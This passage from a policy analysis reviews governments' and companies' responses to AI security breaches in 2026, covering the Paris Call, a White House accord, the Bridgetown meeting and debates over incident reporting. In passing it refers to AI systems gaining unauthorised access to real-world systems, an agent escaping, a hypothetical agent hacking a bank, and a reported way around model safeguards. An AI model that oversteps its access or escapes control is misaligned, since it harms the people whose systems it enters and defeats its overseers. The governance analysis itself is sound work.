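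Seven companies had made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023, including having outsiders test their models. The accord's provisions for an auditor and a board committee also resemble the corporate governance rules that Congress imposed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial auditors can check accounts against established standards, but there are no agreed equivalents for AI safety, so a company could probably pass an audit against rules it chose itself. The accord might still be useful if Congress later wanted to make audits compulsory, because lawmakers could start from a practice the largest companies had already accepted.

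The administration could act forcefully when it wanted to. In June, before the breaches, it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The directive was far stronger than anything governments agreed internationally in the autumn. It also had the faults one would expect of an improvised power, since a partial restriction became a complete shutdown and it was unclear how anyone could review the evidence.

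### Paris and Bridgetown

France, which had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, issued its own. President Macron gathered about fifty participants on 9 November, many by video, and presented the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It followed up talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, before the July breach.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promised to publish their systems' known risks, build ways to interrupt the systems, and let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistle-blowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. Both would develop a common framework for evaluations, use the work of the renamed network of safety institutes, and publish non-sensitive results in one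 public repository. They would also strengthen early warning and study creating a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Sixteen companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the French presidency was generous in describing the Paris text as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response. The text does go further on incident warnings and is more specific than the leaders' call. It also gives some of the work to an existing organisation, an approach that Wilkinson and colleagues' historical cases support. But the French communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the call lacked means of enforcement.

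Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September call. Britain, Japan and Bessent took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that states could monitor models in different ways. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and had spoken of brokering a global agreement. If G20 leaders adopt the Carolina Principles first, he will be asking them to revise a position they took only months earlier.

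Macron later reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. In dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), he argues that accepting the principles should be a condition of access to markets. This is a version of the certification plan by Trager and others, and it would add a penalty for refusing, which the Paris Call lacks. It would also require the European Union to act, but no EU official was on the list of participants in Paris.

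The last large meeting took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres, who was to leave office at the end of December, asked states to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would help countries build compatible national systems, but it would not be a treaty or a regulation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary guide with the same name in 2023.

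Poorer countries have good reason to want this. According to figures from the UN's technology envoy, quoted by HeadTopics, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked more concretely for purchase contracts that let a government switch off an AI system it has bought. She also wanted an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. The switch would not stop a foreign agent that Barbados had never bought, but even a small country could write that condition into its next contract without anyone else's permission.

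Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing at Bridgetown. The meeting's declaration proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion but named no donors.

Two days after Bridgetown, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported a much more divided UN. A General Assembly committee had voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, for a Russian resolution against the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies. In March 2024, the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026).

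### What the measures drew on

The earlier designs in the table are the closest precedents. In most cases there is no record of what the drafters consulted.

| Measure | Closest earlier design | Readiness when proposed | Result by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, 2 September | American policy against new AI regulators | Complete text | A promise to avoid new bodies |
| British prohibition bill, 8 September | MIRI's draft agreement, for an international ban | Bill | No new power |
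| Leaders' call, 21 September | UN advisory body's 2024 outline | Short list of functions | A request to explore an institution |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | Incident monitoring planned in 2024, Biological Weapons Convention | Ideas | No obligation |
| American–Chinese dialogue, 25 September | Cold War hotline and accident agreement | Idea with a meeting date | Talks, and a channel still in preparation |
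| White House accord, 29 September | Company promises of 2023 | Signed text | A promise by six companies |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Seoul commitments, network of institutes | Signed text | A promise, with some work for an existing network |
| Bridgetown framework, 23 November | Voluntary national risk frameworks | Idea | An invitation to begin talks |

None of these measures created an international body that can give orders to a developer. The year's one new intergovernmental organisation was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The number of signatories had risen from 29 to 38, and Russia's decree accepting the founding agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The organisation shows that governments were willing to join a new AI body when a sponsor offered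 one, though it does not address the breaches.

### Missing designs or unwilling governments

Governments may have had an opportunity to act in the autumn, but nobody had a usable design. The leaders asked states to explore, the Paris signatories agreed to study, and Guterres asked for discussions to begin. After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments turned existing guidelines into two treaties within five months. Four months after the Hugging Face breach, no comparable text on AI incidents was close to adoption.

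The opposite reading is that plenty of designs for institutions existed and the major powers didn't want them. Researchers had described dozens, many modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MIRI had published a full draft treaty. The United States campaigned against new bodies soon after the July breach. China endorsed the same American text and promoted an organisation of its own. Attaching a finished draft to the leaders' call would not have changed Trump's speech the next day.

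The UN's work on autonomous weapons supports this second reading. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the subject came up at the UN in 2013. Governments have had thirteen years to prepare a treaty, but shortly before the Bridgetown summit they only extended the talks to 2028. More preparation would probably not help much with autonomous weapons.

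But unwillingness in Washington and Beijing cannot explain why the willing countries did so little with one another. The 32 states and the Commission did not need American consent to agree on a definition of a serious incident, a one-page reporting form and a list of duty officers. Nothing reported by late November suggests that they had done so. The more likely explanation is that nobody had written the form. It is partly true that these governments would have had little to report, because the incidents happen inside American laboratories, but Australia had an incident on its own government's system, and the European Commission can demand documents from any company that sells frontier models in Europe.

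Both readings therefore seem partly right. There is no inspectorate because the major powers refused one, while much of the delay in the smaller tasks came from not having drafts ready. The US–China channel fits this pattern, since the two governments agreed to it and then had to work out how it would operate.

Having rival sponsors may also have slowed the response. France, Britain, the Nordic leaders and the UN had separate initiatives with overlapping supporters and much the same content. In September, an incident-reporting text that any of them could have adopted would have been more useful than a fourth statement that reporting is important.

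Aguirre responded to the September speeches by saying that the situation needed practical solutions. He asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous development, and exclude companies that don't comply from its market. His demands were stronger than the leaders', and none depended on the UN. But he presented them as four bullet points, so a minister who agreed with all of them would still have needed somebody to draft a law.

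### The case against waiting for a shock

A more basic criticism is that governments and advocates should never have relied on an event like this. Leicht worried that the first big shock would push governments towards the wrong rules. In 2026, governments mostly responded to the breaches with statements, which do less damage than the wrong rules but still use up attention. Leaders who have signed a statement may feel they have dealt with the subject. If incidents become routine, each new one may also attract less interest than the last.

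The timing of the existing laws is another reason not to wait for a crisis. Legislators had passed the binding rules on frontier models that mattered in 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's law, before the July breach. Neither followed an AI disaster, although the sudden popularity of ChatGPT affected the European rules on general-purpose models. The breaches led to promises within weeks, but by late November no international response had produced a binding rule.

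In a November paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University makes the legal argument that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone before any crime or reportable incident occurs. On this view, a government that waits for an incident acts too late. Fusco would have developers notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and restrict access where serious cyber capabilities could foreseeably do harm. He does not propose a licensing system.

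The 2026 breaches were not severe enough to change the American position on international rules. A worse event might change it, but the longer a government waits for one that persuades everyone, the more likely it is to face one it cannot contain.

Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that this criticism overlooks what the shock achieved. The signatories of the September call referred directly to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and so many leaders would probably not have endorsed even the idea of an international institution without those breaches. China and the United States also agreed on an incident channel. This is a fair defence of using a shock when it comes, but a weaker one of postponing work until then, because the same leaders could have signed a better text if somebody had started it in the spring.

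Scheduled events also offer opportunities for policy change, and Cairney's Canadian evidence suggests that predictable events do so more often than disasters. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, the second UN Global Dialogue is due in May 2027, and Britain holds the G20 presidency that year. The countries that signed the leaders' call have until May to write a definition of an incident, a reporting form and a first capability threshold, which they can bring to the Dialogue whether or not another agent has escaped by then.
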